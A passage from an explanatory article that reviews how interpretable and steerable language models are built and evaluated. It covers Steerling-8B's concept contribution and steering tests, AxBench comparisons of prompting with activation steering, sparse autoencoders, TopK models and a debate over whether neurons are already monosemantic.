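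It is tempting to conclude that nearly nine tenths of the output comes from concepts with names. But the formula counts the unnamed, unknown concepts too. Suppose the known concepts contribute 2 to the logit of "goal", the unknown concepts 5 and the residual 1. The contribution is

(2 + 5) / (2 + 5 + 1) = 0.875

which is almost exactly Steerling-8B's average. Yet the named concepts supply only 2 of the 8, or a quarter. With 6 from the known concepts and 1 from the unknown ones, the result would again be 0.875, and the named concepts would supply three quarters.

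Guide Labs doesn't seem to have published the share of the output that runs through named concepts. Some evidence hints that the unknown concepts matter a great deal. Almost all of the named concepts describe content, so something else has to supply most of the grammar. In a test at the 1.5-billion-parameter scale, Madsen and colleagues also compressed the embeddings of the unknown concepts, changing nothing else, and the contribution fell from about 0.90 to 0.80. For each token, the finished model can use at most 32 known concepts and 128 unknown ones.

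The missing number isn't hard to obtain. Guide Labs says its code includes a notebook that splits each predicted token's logit into known, unknown and residual contributions. Anyone who downloads the model could run the notebook on a large sample of text and average the results, preferably with separate averages for words like "the" and words like "goal". Unknown concepts may still be meaningful. *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* describes how Guide Labs examines the tokens that each one favours to find out what it represents. These interpretations are made after training, so they need the same checks as any other post-hoc interpretation.

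Even the named share could mislead, because the formula looks at one token at a time. What decides between two tokens is the difference between their logits:

| Token | Known | Unknown | Residual | Logit | Concept contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "goal" | 1 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 0.875 |
| "fee" | 1 | 6 | −1 | 6 | 0.875 |

If these were the only two options, "goal" would be 88% likely. This preference comes entirely from the residual, although the concept module gets a score of 0.875 for both tokens. Large contributions that cancel each other cause a similar problem. If the known part adds 5, the unknown part subtracts 5 and the residual adds 1, the score is 0.91, even though the logit equals the residual.

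A better measure would compare the chosen token with its closest competitors and report how much of the difference comes from named concepts. One could also remove the named concepts' contribution and count how often the model chooses a different token. Either test would detect bypass through the unknown concepts, which does not change the published measure.

### A language model as the judge of names

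To measure alignment, Madsen and colleagues multiply a concept's embedding by the stored vector of every token in the vocabulary and select the tokens with the highest results. For a concept called "academic publishers", these might include "Wiley" and "paperback". A language model then receives the concept's name, its description and the tokens, and rates from 1 to 5 how well they match. The score of 3.77 is an average over a random sample of concepts.

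This result is encouraging because no loss term explicitly rewards a concept for favouring the words that express it, at least during pretraining. The judge's scores also reflect real differences between models. In small tests, models that relied entirely on their own activations by the end of training scored about 2.6, while those that continued to receive true labels half the time scored about 3.7. A language model is a sensible judge for such comparisons because it can rate thousands of concepts by the same standard.

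It is less reliable as evidence that the names are right, because the judge, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B-Instruct, is the same model that tagged the texts and named the concepts. If it interprets a concept oddly, it may accept tokens that fit the same odd interpretation. The human study of the names partly addresses this, but it used words from labelled passages. The obvious next step would be to repeat the study with the tokens that Steerling-8B's concepts favour.

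An average rating of 3.77 also doesn't determine how many concepts fail. Nearly all of them could be rated about 4, or 69% could be rated 5 and 31% rated 1. In the second case, a reader could trust most names completely but about 10,000 not at all.

Some errors don't show up in a list of top tokens. The sport neuron that carried information about gender could have "match", "striker" and "season" as its top tokens and get full marks. The list also doesn't show when the concept becomes active, so a sport neuron that fires on court reports could get full marks. For a concept such as sarcasm, it is hard to think of any tokens that would justify a 5.

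### Tests by others

Guide Labs, which developed Steerling-8B, made all of these measurements, from the model's benchmark scores to the ratings of its concepts. The measurements may still be accurate, and Madsen and colleagues report several results that are unfavorable to their model. Independent tests could settle some of the open questions, and other researchers can run such tests because Guide Labs has released the weights.

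Discussion outside the company has mostly been about principles. A forum post with the same title as the announcement, *Steerling-8B*, objects that training activations to match labels could make a model appear interpretable even if the named concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. This is too pessimistic about the last step, where every active concept adds something to the logits unless its embedding has no effect on any token. But the worry is justified when it comes to how much each concept adds, and concept contribution can't resolve it.

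In an outside experiment, *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) overwrites the activations of known concepts in the released Steerling-8B to test whether this corrects the model's mistakes. The paper also tries such methods on an ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, and concludes overall that they can't correct errors even when the model contains the information needed. It describes Steerling-8B's concepts as medical, but only 8% of them fall under medicine, so few may have been relevant to the mistakes.

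The experiment doesn't repeat any of the four measurements, but the share of the logits that comes from named concepts might help explain its result. If that share was only a quarter on these questions, changing the named concepts would often leave the wrong answer in place. If it was three quarters, something else would have to explain the result, such as concepts that are active but poorly named.

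## How does steering by built-in concepts compare with other ways of control?

Madsen and colleagues found that steering Steerling-8B with its built-in concepts made those concepts show up more strongly in the text than describing them in a prompt did. But the prompted text read much better, and prompting scored higher overall. In tests on other models, prompting also beat fine-tuning and was far ahead of most methods that change hidden states.

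### Turning a concept up

In CB-LLM, steering means overwriting the value of a concept neuron. Steerling-8B's method instead pushes the hidden state in the direction of the concept's embedding:

1. Divide the embedding K_c by its length, which gives a direction e_c of length 1.
2. For every token y, compute e_c · W_y, the amount by which this direction raises the token's logit. The largest of these amounts is the concept's peak.
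3. Choose a target τ for the largest effect and set the strength to γ = τ / peak.
4. Add γ × e_c to the hidden state at every position that is still hidden, at every layer from a chosen one onward.

In the toy model, "sport" has the embedding (2, 0), so its direction is (1, 0). Adding this direction to the last hidden state raises "goal" by 1.5, "fee" by 0.5 and "soup" by 0. The peak is 1.5, so a target of 3 requires a strength of 2. Adding (2, 0) then raises "goal" by 3 and "fee" by 1. "Player transfers", with the embedding (0, 1), has a peak of 1, so it requires a strength of 3.

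This calibration allows the same target to be used for all concepts, but it equalises only their largest effects. "Player transfers" raises "goal" and "fee" by 3 each, so it makes both more likely than "soup" without changing which of the two is more likely.

To steer towards several concepts at once, Madsen and colleagues add the concepts' embeddings and normalise the sum. For "sport" and "player transfers", the sum is (2, 1), which becomes about (0.89, 0.45). Sport gets twice the weight because its embedding is longer, whether or not the user wants that.

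### Turning a concept down

To suppress a concept, Madsen and colleagues use a negative strength, which pushes the hidden state the other way. They also lower the logits directly:

ℓ_v → ℓ_v − s × ReLU(e_c · W_v)

where s is the strength of suppression. The ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, is there because a direction lowers some logits as well as raising others. Suppose the toy vocabulary also contains "recipe", with the stored list (−1, 0). Subtracting the effect of "sport" with s = 2 and no ReLU would lower "goal" by 3 and "fee" by 1, but it would raise "recipe" by 2. A model told to avoid sport would start writing about recipes. In Madsen and colleagues' example, plain subtraction of a concept for academic and commercial publishing promoted the unrelated tokens "problem" and "breakpoints". With the ReLU, such tokens keep their logits.

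The negative push on the hidden state can have the same side effect, though. Adding −2 × (1, 0) to the last hidden state also raises "recipe" by 2, and the ReLU formula can't undo that because it changes only tokens the concept favours. Madsen and colleagues report steering scores only for adding a concept, so it is unclear how well suppression works.

### Pushing through the earlier layers

Madsen and colleagues describe steering as a "closed-form edit" of the concept's term in each logit, meaning that a formula gives its effect. This is true of the subtraction at the output, but not of their push, which starts at an earlier layer and passes through nonlinear layers. It would be true of a push applied only to the last hidden state, because everything after that is linear.

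Suppose a later layer contains a neuron that subtracts 1.5 from the first entry of the hidden state for every unit by which that entry exceeds 3. From the hidden state (2, 1), a push of 1 along the sport direction gives (3, 1). The neuron stays off, and "goal" gains 1.5, as the formula predicts. A push of 2 gives (4, 1), which the neuron reduces to (2.5, 1). "Goal" then gains only 0.75 instead of the predicted 3, so the larger push has half the effect of the smaller one.

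Repeating the addition causes another mismatch because the calibration formula doesn't include the number of layers. If the push is added at each of the last four layers and the layers simply pass it on, "goal" gains 12 rather than the target of 3. One can therefore still split the logits of the steered text exactly afterward, but can't predict them from the embedding alone.

In the first steering tests, roughly a third of the concepts had activations that stayed near zero throughout the text, however strong the push. The push can still affect the output in such cases, because the known part, the unknown part and the residual always add up to the hidden state, but it then reaches the logits through the unlabelled channel. Someone who examined the steered text with Steerling-8B's own tools would find that the concept had contributed almost nothing.

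Madsen and colleagues also write that other existing models cannot be controlled without prompts. But soon afterwards they describe injecting directions into hidden states as well established, citing four earlier papers. CB-LLM can also generate text on a chosen topic without a prompt.

Their narrower claim is more defensible. Other methods have to estimate a direction from a finished model, while Steerling-8B already has a parameter for each concept and uses it to compute its output. However, it uses that parameter only in the concept module, after the last layer, and a layer halfway through the model may represent sport in a different direction. Methods that estimate directions can estimate a separate one for each layer, as *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) describes.

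### Steering against prompting in Steerling-8B

To test steering, Madsen and colleagues drew 72 concepts at random and had the model continue a fixed prompt for 128 tokens. For comparison, they put the concept's name and description in front of the prompt and left the hidden states alone. Mistral-Small-3.1-24B-Instruct then gave each continuation two ratings from 0 to 2, one for how clearly the concept was present and one for how fluent and coherent the text was. They combined the average ratings with the harmonic mean,

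2 / (1/concept + 1/quality)

which is low whenever either rating is low. They ran the full comparison only on a checkpoint from late in pretraining and later repeated the steered condition on improved versions:

| Version and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, prompted | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
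| 10 billion more tokens, steered | 1.208 | 0.989 | 1.088 |
| 10 billion more tokens with steering training, steered | 1.244 | 1.139 | 1.189 |
| Final mid-trained model, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steered text was rated 39% lower than prompted text, but only 12% lower than text with no steering. Madsen and colleagues call the loss of quality under steering substantial, and it is when compared with prompted text. But most of that gap exists because prompting made the text better, perhaps because a name and a description gave the model something definite to write about.

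The test may have been unfair to both methods. It favored prompting because the judge received the same name and description as the model, so a continuation could score well by merely echoing the description. But prompting was also disadvantaged because this version of Steerling-8B had not been trained to follow instructions. The judge is also the model that tagged the texts and named the concepts, which could affect either score.

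The harmonic mean of two averages also doesn't show whether the same texts score well on both measures. If half the continuations were full of the concept but unreadable (scoring 2 and 0) and the other half were fluent but off topic (0 and 2), both averages and their harmonic mean would be 1, even though every text failed on one measure. When Madsen and colleagues computed the harmonic mean for each text and then averaged the results, the pretrained model's score fell from 1.020 to 0.843 and the final model's from 1.148 to 0.963. They don't report this figure for prompting.

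### Teaching the model to respond

Madsen and colleagues attribute the weak results to pretraining, which never included injected concepts, so steering did not meet their own condition of validity. They therefore added four short phases to mid-training in which they injected concepts and trained the model to react to them. The data, about 400 million tokens, marked which tokens express each concept, not just which passages do.

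Training used two losses alongside the usual language-modelling loss. The respond loss is the average of −log k_c over the positions with an injection, where k_c is the activation of the injected concept. It pushes that activation towards 1, so the model learns to detect the concept when somebody injects it. The express loss is the average of −log P(typical words), where the typical words are tokens that are unusually common in passages about the concept. For "sport", these might include "match" and "striker".

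In the table, another 10 billion tokens of ordinary training without the steering phases raised the concept rating from 1.072 to 1.208. The steering phases added only 0.036 to that, but they raised the quality rating by 0.150. So their main benefit was better text while the model was being steered. Scores on five ordinary benchmarks hardly changed. The small gain in the concept rating could be due to chance, since there were only 72 concepts and no error margins.

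The final model's quality rating is 1.064, lower than the 1.139 in this experiment. Its steering phases came near the start of a 150-billion-token run, and it used a different mix of data, so it may have forgotten part of what it learned.

After mid-training, steering by built-in concepts has an overall score of 1.148, close to the 1.156 for prompting, but prompting was tested only on the pretrained model. Mid-training improved the model on every benchmark, and its data included FLAN, a collection of tasks phrased as instructions, so prompting probably improved too. Madsen and colleagues don't report a new score for it.

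### Prompts, fine-tuning and directions on the same task

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful comparison of rival methods. It tested about a dozen methods on 500 concepts, using the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 model. Each method that needed training got 144 short examples per concept. The models then had to respond to ordinary instructions while also including the concept in their answers.

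A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, fluency and fit to the instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero. For methods with an adjustable strength, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on half of the instructions and tested the best one on the other half.

They also measured how well most methods detect a concept in existing text. Their measure is the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher score than a text without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table gives averages over both models.

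| Method | What does the steering | Steering (0–2) | Detection (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Instructions written by another language model | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | A trained edit of the hidden states | 0.741 | – |
| Full fine-tuning | New values for all weights | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA | A small trained correction to the weights | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | One direction, trained to detect and to steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
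| Difference in means | One direction, computed from averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | One feature, chosen by its description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder with labels | One feature, chosen by how well it detects | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | One direction, trained only to detect | 0.098 | 0.940 |

(Full fine-tuning covers only the smaller model and 20 concepts.)

Prompting clearly outperforms steering, and its lead is wider on the larger model. Prompting scored about 0.71 on the smaller Gemma and 1.07 on the larger one, while ReFT-r1, a steering method, fell from 0.57 to 0.52. A larger model follows instructions better, but adding a direction to its hidden states doesn't necessarily work better.

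The probe detects concepts about as well as any method in the table but is almost useless for steering. Similarly, choosing a sparse autoencoder's features by how well they detect concepts greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. Without adversarial training, CB-LLM's neurons also detected topics but barely controlled the topic of the generated text.

ReFT-r1 did much better with a single direction because Wu and colleagues trained that direction both to detect the concept and to steer the text. During training, the method detects the concept with ReLU(h · w), where h is a hidden state and w is the direction, and then adds w to the hidden states with a strength that depends on the detected values. The result is a kind of concept neuron that can be fitted to an already trained model with 144 examples. ReFT-r1 scored 0.633 at one layer of the smaller Gemma, close to the 0.698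 for prompting in the same setting. Built-in concepts therefore need to be compared with ReFT-r1 as well as with prompting.

Madsen and colleagues say they followed AxBench's protocol, but their scores are not comparable with AxBench's because they left out the rating for following instructions and used a fixed prompt, their own concepts and a different judge. If a user asked for mortgage advice and got a fluent match report, AxBench would give the answer 0 for ignoring the instruction. Steerling-8B's judge also marks down text that doesn't connect to the prompt, but only as part of the quality rating.

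### Where a steering vector comes from

A steering vector is a direction that researchers estimate from a trained model's hidden states and add to those states to change the output. Steerling-8B's method performs the same addition but differs in where the direction comes from.

The simplest way to get a steering vector is to subtract one average hidden state from another. If the average is (2, 1) in texts about sport and (0.5, 1.5) in other texts, the vector is (1.5, −0.5). It includes every average difference between the two sets of texts, so if most of the sports texts are about men, part of the vector will stand for gender.

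*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) lists four ways to estimate a direction: principal components, linear regression, logistic regression and Recursive Feature Machines. These can give different directions for the same texts, which supports Madsen and colleagues' complaint that an estimated direction depends on the procedure. But an embedding that a model learns in training also depends on how it was produced, including the annotator's labels, the losses and the random starting point.

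Recursive Feature Machines are the most elaborate of these methods. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) describes them as a loop:

1. Fit a flexible predictor (kernel ridge regression) that estimates from a hidden state how strongly the concept is present.
2. At each training text, compute the gradient g, which lists how fast the prediction changes with each entry of the hidden state.
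3. Average the products g_i × g_j over all texts for every pair of entries i and j. The result is a table of how much each entry, and each pair of entries, matters to the prediction.
4. Use this table to stretch the hidden states along the directions that matter, and fit the predictor again.

After the last round, the concept vector is the top eigenvector of the table of gradient products, which is the direction in which the predictor is most sensitive. Products work better than plain averages because gradients can cancel. If the gradient is (2, 0) at one text and (−2, 0) at another, their average is (0, 0), but the products still show that only the first entry matters. The products lose the sign, so researchers flip the vector if it correlates negatively with the labels.

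A February 2026 study in *Science* used such vectors for 512 concepts and found that larger models were often easier to steer. AxBench, which didn't include Recursive Feature Machines, found no such trend for difference in means, which scored 0.24 on both sizes of Gemma. The methods, models and tasks all differ, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they make it risky to claim that size helps in general.

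### Steering with sparse autoencoders

Like Steerling-8B, a sparse autoencoder provides a ready-made list of directions, but it finds them without labels after the model is trained. Its encoder turns a hidden state into a long list of features, most of them zero, and its decoder adds up the features' directions to rebuild the hidden state.

Steering means setting a feature to a chosen value, decoding the list of feature values and adding back the error, which is the part of the hidden state that the autoencoder failed to rebuild. Suppose the hidden state is (2, 1) and the rebuilt state is (1.8, 0.8), so the error is (0.2, 0.2). The feature for sport has the value 0.9 and the direction (2, 0). Setting its value to 3 changes the rebuilt state to (6, 0.8), and adding the error gives (6.2, 1). The procedure has added (4.2, 0) to the hidden state, which is again a push along one direction. Like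 Steerling-8B's residual, the error preserves what the listed features miss.

AxBench's low scores for this method partly reflect poor descriptions. Its concepts came from automatic descriptions of the autoencoders' own features, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge tend to be about individual words rather than broader ideas. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) therefore replaced the descriptions with topic tags, such as "baseball", that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and looked for the tag that this share predicted best. They kept the 50 best pairs of features and tags.

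With these labels, sparse autoencoders scored far above their earlier 0.165 and came close to LoRA's AxBench average, which was about 0.59 on the larger Gemma. They still scored below prompting.

Some of the difference may come from an easier choice of concepts. Wu and colleagues fixed the list of concepts first and then asked each method to produce them. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only topics with a well-matched feature, and they dropped features that scored poorly on a separate measure of steering. They report that even without that filter, the features matched their labels surprisingly well in steering. Their result shows that an autoencoder contains some features that steer well, but it may not have one for the particular concept a user wants.

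They also say that they chose a separate strength for each feature, whereas AxBench used one strength for all. But AxBench reports choosing the strength separately for every concept, so this is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic doubt about whether the features are the model's own. They trained ordinary autoencoders alongside versions in which they fixed part of the network at random values or kept it close to them. The restricted versions did almost as well as the ordinary ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting concepts with a few features (0.69 against 0.72). On targeted edits of the model's behaviour, they scored 0.73 against 0.72.

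"Random" is a little strong for one of these versions, which let each direction move until its cosine similarity with its random starting point fell to 0.8. At that limit, a direction of length 1 has a learned part of length 0.6, which leaves considerable room for learning. This was also the version that matched ordinary training on interpretability. But Korznikov and colleagues found the same problem in artificial data, where they knew the true features. Three of four types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, even though they accounted for about 71% of the variation.

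Features may still steer the text, but an edit can work whether or not it uses one of the model's own features, so successful edits are weak evidence that the features' names are accurate. Steerling-8B's evaluation lacks a comparable control. One could average the stored lists for "match", "striker" and similar tokens, which requires no concept training, and check whether the trained embedding for "sport" steers better.

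### Adding named concepts to an autoencoder

Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, combine the two approaches for models that process images. They first examined a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 neurons, trained on the hidden states of an image encoder. A tool matched each neuron to a word, and they used the strength of the match as the neuron's interpretability score. To measure steerability, they gave a vision-language model a plain white image, overwrote the neuron and asked for one word describing the picture. The closer this word was in meaning to the one matched to the neuron, the higher the steerability score.

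Only 19% of the neurons were above average in both interpretability and steerability. A low share was likely because the cutoffs were averages. Of all the neurons, 39% were above average in interpretability and 44% in steerability, so 17% would be above average in both if the two scores were unrelated. The actual share is only slightly higher, so knowing one score helps little in predicting the other, which matters more than the low share itself. Many concepts were also missing, as the autoencoder covered only 28% of a list of 20,000 common English words.

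Kulkarni and colleagues then deleted the neurons with the lowest combined scores and trained a small concept bottleneck alongside the rest, with neurons for user-specified concepts. They report average gains of 32.1% in interpretability and 14.5% in steerability. Deleting the worst neurons raises the average by itself, so the added concepts account for only part of these gains. The steering task is also very different from writing. A neuron that makes a model answer "dishwasher" to a white image might do very little to steer a paragraph about kitchens.

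Still, this way of getting named controls takes less compute than pretraining a model like Steerling-8B. It doesn't change the original model's weights, and a user can choose the list of concepts after the model is trained.

### What a concept has that a prompt doesn't

A prompt can specify anything that words can describe, including how concepts relate to each other. For example, a user can write "Report on the sale of a football club, from the point of view of a disappointed fan", whereas adding the embeddings for sport, business and disappointment doesn't specify who is disappointed or why. Prompting also requires no access to the model's internals, and it works better as models get better at following instructions.

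A user can set the strength of a built-in concept to any number, whereas a prompt such as "mention sport slightly more" doesn't specify an exact amount. In practice, the control is less smooth than this suggests. In AxBench, for every method with an adjustable strength, answers fitted their instructions progressively less well as the strength increased.

Steering also adds the concept outside the prompt. A user can tell a chatbot to ignore its instructions, and Wu and colleagues name such jailbreaks as a weakness of prompting. A user's message can't remove a number that a program adds to the model's hidden states, although the rest of the conversation may still outweigh it. Neither AxBench's main comparison nor Steerling-8B's steering test measured resistance to jailbreaks.

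The advantage most specific to built-in concepts is that reading and steering use the same parts. If a summary of a company's accounts keeps drifting into football, a user of Steerling-8B can look up which concepts contributed most to the unwanted words, find "sport" among them, turn it down and check its contribution again. Adding "don't mention football" to the prompt might work just as well, but it wouldn't explain the drift. A steering vector could also remove it, but only after somebody had guessed the cause and collected examples. This advantage depends on the named concepts accounting for a large share of the output, and on the injected concept becoming active. Before mid-training, the injected concept did not become active in a third of cases.

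Madsen and colleagues compared steering only with prompting and with no steering, so we don't yet know whether the built-in directions are better than estimated ones. The direct test would use Steerling-8B for both. Researchers would estimate a difference in means and a ReFT-r1 direction for the same 72 concepts from the model's hidden states, inject them at the same layers, and have the same judge rate the results.

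## Can interpretable neurons arise without concept labels?

CB-LLM and Steerling-8B start with a list of concepts and train neurons to match them. Researchers can instead train a network so that each neuron responds to a narrow range of things, then name the neurons afterwards. This avoids labelling billions of passages, and the model can form neurons for things nobody would have listed. But someone then has to check the names, and even a correctly named neuron may have little control over the text.

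### Keeping only the largest values

Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, trained small transformers whose hidden states consist mostly of zeros. At the end of every layer except the last two, the model keeps the k largest entries of the hidden state and sets the others to zero. They used k = 64, with hidden states of 1,024 or 2,048 entries. With six entries and k = 2, the operation looks like this:

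(0.2, 3, 0.1, 1.5, 0.4, −1) → (0, 3, 0, 1.5, 0, 0)

In an ordinary transformer, individual entries of the hidden state have no special role. TopK gives them one because it compares individual entries, so rotating the hidden state would change which entries it keeps.

Introducing the limit gradually over the first fifth of the run improved training. Halfway through this period, the entries outside the top k keep half their value, so the example would give (0.1, 3, 0.05, 1.5, 0.2, 0).

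Some sparse autoencoders also use TopK, but in a second network. If such an autoencoder has no feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model may not represent the bridge separately, or the autoencoder may have missed it. A TopK model avoids this ambiguity because the sparse entries are its own hidden state. Researchers can also follow the same entry through training. During the first 1,000 training steps of one model, entry 894 responded selectively to the word "work" only in the lower layers. Later, it did so in nearly all layers. With autoencoders, researchers would have to train a new one for each stage and then match their features.

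There are other ways to impose sparsity. Takahashi and colleagues name codebook features as the closest earlier design. These use vector quantisation, which replaces values with entries from a learned list. OpenAI's *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* is about networks in which the connections are sparse instead of the activations.

### What sparsity costs

Takahashi and colleagues trained each TopK model and its ordinary ("dense") counterpart on about 20 billion tokens. The table shows their results for 24-layer models. The first two rows give perplexity (lower is better), and the others give accuracy in percent. The last column gives the accuracy of random guessing.

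| Test | Dense, 1,024 entries | TopK, 1,024 entries | Dense, 2,048 entries | TopK, 2,048 entries | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out web text | 11.76 | 14.96 | 9.33 | 11.63 | – |
| Wikitext | 15.99 | 25.93 | 11.73 | 21.98 | – |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 31.61 | 33.32 | 38.81 | 35.11 | – |
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 56.27 | 30.51 | 64.06 | 32.62 | 25 |
| HellaSwag (sensible continuations) | 32.11 | 25.95 | 37.49 | 27.90 | 25 |
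| WinoGrande (what a phrase refers to) | 48.93 | 49.57 | 53.20 | 52.33 | 50 |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 21.80 | 23.60 | 25.40 | 27.80 | 25 |

They describe the smaller model's accuracies as "largely on par" with the dense model's, and say the larger model's differ by just a few points. This is wrong for ARC-Easy, where accuracy falls by 26 points in the smaller model and 31 in the larger one. On ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, sparsity removes between 77% and 87% of the dense models' advantage over guessing. The TopK models perform about as well as the dense ones on WinoGrande and OpenBookQA, but the dense models are close to guessing there too, so sparsity had little advantage to remove.

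On held-out web text, the wider TopK model has about the same perplexity as the narrower dense one (11.63 against 11.76), so sparsity raises perplexity about as much as halving the length of the hidden state does. The increase from sparsity is considerably larger on Wikitext, which differs more from the training data.

Leaving the last two layers dense reduces the increase in perplexity caused by TopK. In a model with eight layers and 1,024 entries, perplexity on held-out web text was 19.40 with TopK in every layer, 17.06 with one dense layer at the end, 16.13 with two, and 14.67 without TopK. The dense layers resemble the unlabelled channel in CB-LLM and Steerling-8B, in that the model performs better when part of it is unconstrained, but that part is harder to interpret.

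### Does low entropy mean one concept?

Takahashi and colleagues used two entropy measures to find neurons with narrow meanings. Token entropy is the entropy of different tokens' shares of a neuron's activation, so it is low when a few tokens account for most of the activation. A neuron that responds only to "work" has a token entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to n tokens has a token entropy of log n.

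Token entropy was about 9.4 in the first layers of the ordinary models and 8 to 9 near the output, compared with 6 to 7 in the TopK layers. But sparsity alone could produce such a drop. If each neuron responded equally to an arbitrary sixteenth of the vocabulary (64/1,024) instead of all of it, its entropy would fall by log 16, or about 2.8 with natural logarithms, even if the tokens had nothing in common. An entropy of 6.5 also corresponds to an equal response to about 665 tokens, so the average neuron is far from representing a single word.

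Semantic entropy is meant to detect whether the tokens that most activate a neuron are related. The cosine similarities between the embeddings of every pair of these tokens are sorted into 1,000 bins, with more weight given to common tokens. The score is the entropy of the resulting distribution. TopK layers scored 3.0 to 3.7, and ordinary layers scored 4.3 to 4.4.

But this formula gives a better score when the similarities are close to each other, whether they are high or low. Suppose a neuron responds to "job", "worker" and "salary", with pairwise similarities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The three pairs fall into three bins, so if the tokens are equally common, the entropy is log₂ 3, or 1.58. Suppose another neuron responds to "goal", "soup" and "invoice", and every pair has a similarity of 0.05. All pairs fall into one bin and the entropy is 0, so the neuron with unrelated tokens gets the better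 score. Reporting the average similarity as well would identify such cases.

Takahashi and colleagues took the neurons with low semantic entropy, looked at the tokens that activated each one most on average, and labelled the neurons by hand. This is a reasonable way to find promising neurons, but it doesn't show how many of the model's other neurons would get an equally clear name.

### Four examples of steering

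Takahashi and colleagues steer a TopK model by adding a constant, usually between 5 and 30, to one neuron at every position. In the example with six entries, adding 5 to the third raises it to 5.1. The model keeps only the two largest entries, so the 1.5 becomes 0 and the result is (0, 3, 5.1, 0, 0, 0). Turning one neuron up can therefore switch another off, which doesn't happen in CB-LLM's concept layer.

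Each text started with "Once upon a time", and one result is shown for each of four neurons, named "work", "number", "history" and "science". Without steering, the model began a story about two brothers. Steering with the science neuron produced a fairly coherent story about scientists, and the history neuron produced a passage about Greeks and Romans. The number neuron produced a string of number words and colons with no sentences.

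The work neuron gave a repetitive passage about a power plant and a huge engine. That could count as work in the sense of effort or machinery, but it has little to do with jobs. A person who had seen only this output might well have named the neuron "engines" or "energy". (The caption to the examples does mention a separate neuron for energy, but none of the printed texts comes from it.)

These examples make it plausible that single neurons in a TopK model can change the subject of the text. They can't replace a steerability score, because they don't include a success rate over many samples, a measure of fluency or a comparison with randomly chosen neurons.

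### Are ordinary neurons already readable?

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, doubts that networks need such constraints. He published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* on 15 October 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he estimates from a preliminary audit of the large open model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, roughly 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A pole seems to be one direction, up or down, in which a neuron's value can move.

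Cammarata's argument depends on looking for a different kind of meaning, such as a shape instead of an object. One neuron in an image model fires for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers had long cited it as an arbitrary mixture. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. As evidence, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

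He calls the process behind many such neurons recursive generalisation, in which a neuron first learns one pattern and then extends to related ones. For example, a neuron in a language model responds to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy". Superposition would instead combine unrelated patterns.

The newsletter Hyperdimensional illustrates the change of view with an invented neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, warships and insulin. Italy produces all of them, though they seem unrelated at first. The example also shows how easy it is to find a common thread afterwards. Many countries produce several of these things, and a clever enough person or machine could probably connect almost any five items. Testing the "made in Italy" explanation would require predicting the neuron's response to new things before looking, including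 German sports cars, which shouldn't activate it. The dobermann and the snail's shell are useful evidence for the V-shape explanation because they could have contradicted it.

### From 1.7% to 90%

Cammarata took part in the 2023 attempt to label GPT-2 XL's neurons, which succeeded with only 1.7% of them, Hindustan Times reports. Using newer AI tools, he now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model have one main meaning. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about 4 points, so sampling error can't explain the difference.

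The change in the test might explain the difference. The 2023 scores measured how well a description predicted a neuron's activity. A neuron that fires strongly for football and weakly for dozens of other things has one main meaning, but the description "football" would predict most of its activity badly. The 2023 figure also depends on the cutoff. Feldhus and Kopf's count of about 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8 is only 0.3% of the 307,200 neurons.

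The 1.7% figure for GPT-2 XL counts whole neurons, while the 90% figure for Qwen3-32B counts poles, of which each neuron has two. If 90% of poles have one main function and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have one main function at each pole, and those two functions could be unrelated. The increase from 1.7% to 90% therefore combines the effects of better tools, a larger model, a more generous criterion and a smaller unit. To separate these effects, one could apply the old prediction test to the new descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons.

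Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, also objects to the criterion. According to IBTimes UK, he finds the work interesting but thinks it defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. He called it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Hindustan Times reports that he also worries that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects might do something quite different when combined with one for socks.

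Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. He also suggests that single meanings may matter less than researchers assumed, since he now thinks of neurons as "control flow" (quoted in Hyperdimensional). On this view, researchers should ask what a neuron lets through and what it blocks. The answer would be more useful to someone who wants to steer the model, but finding it requires interventions as well as lists of what makes the neuron fire.

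### Groups of neurons that do a job together

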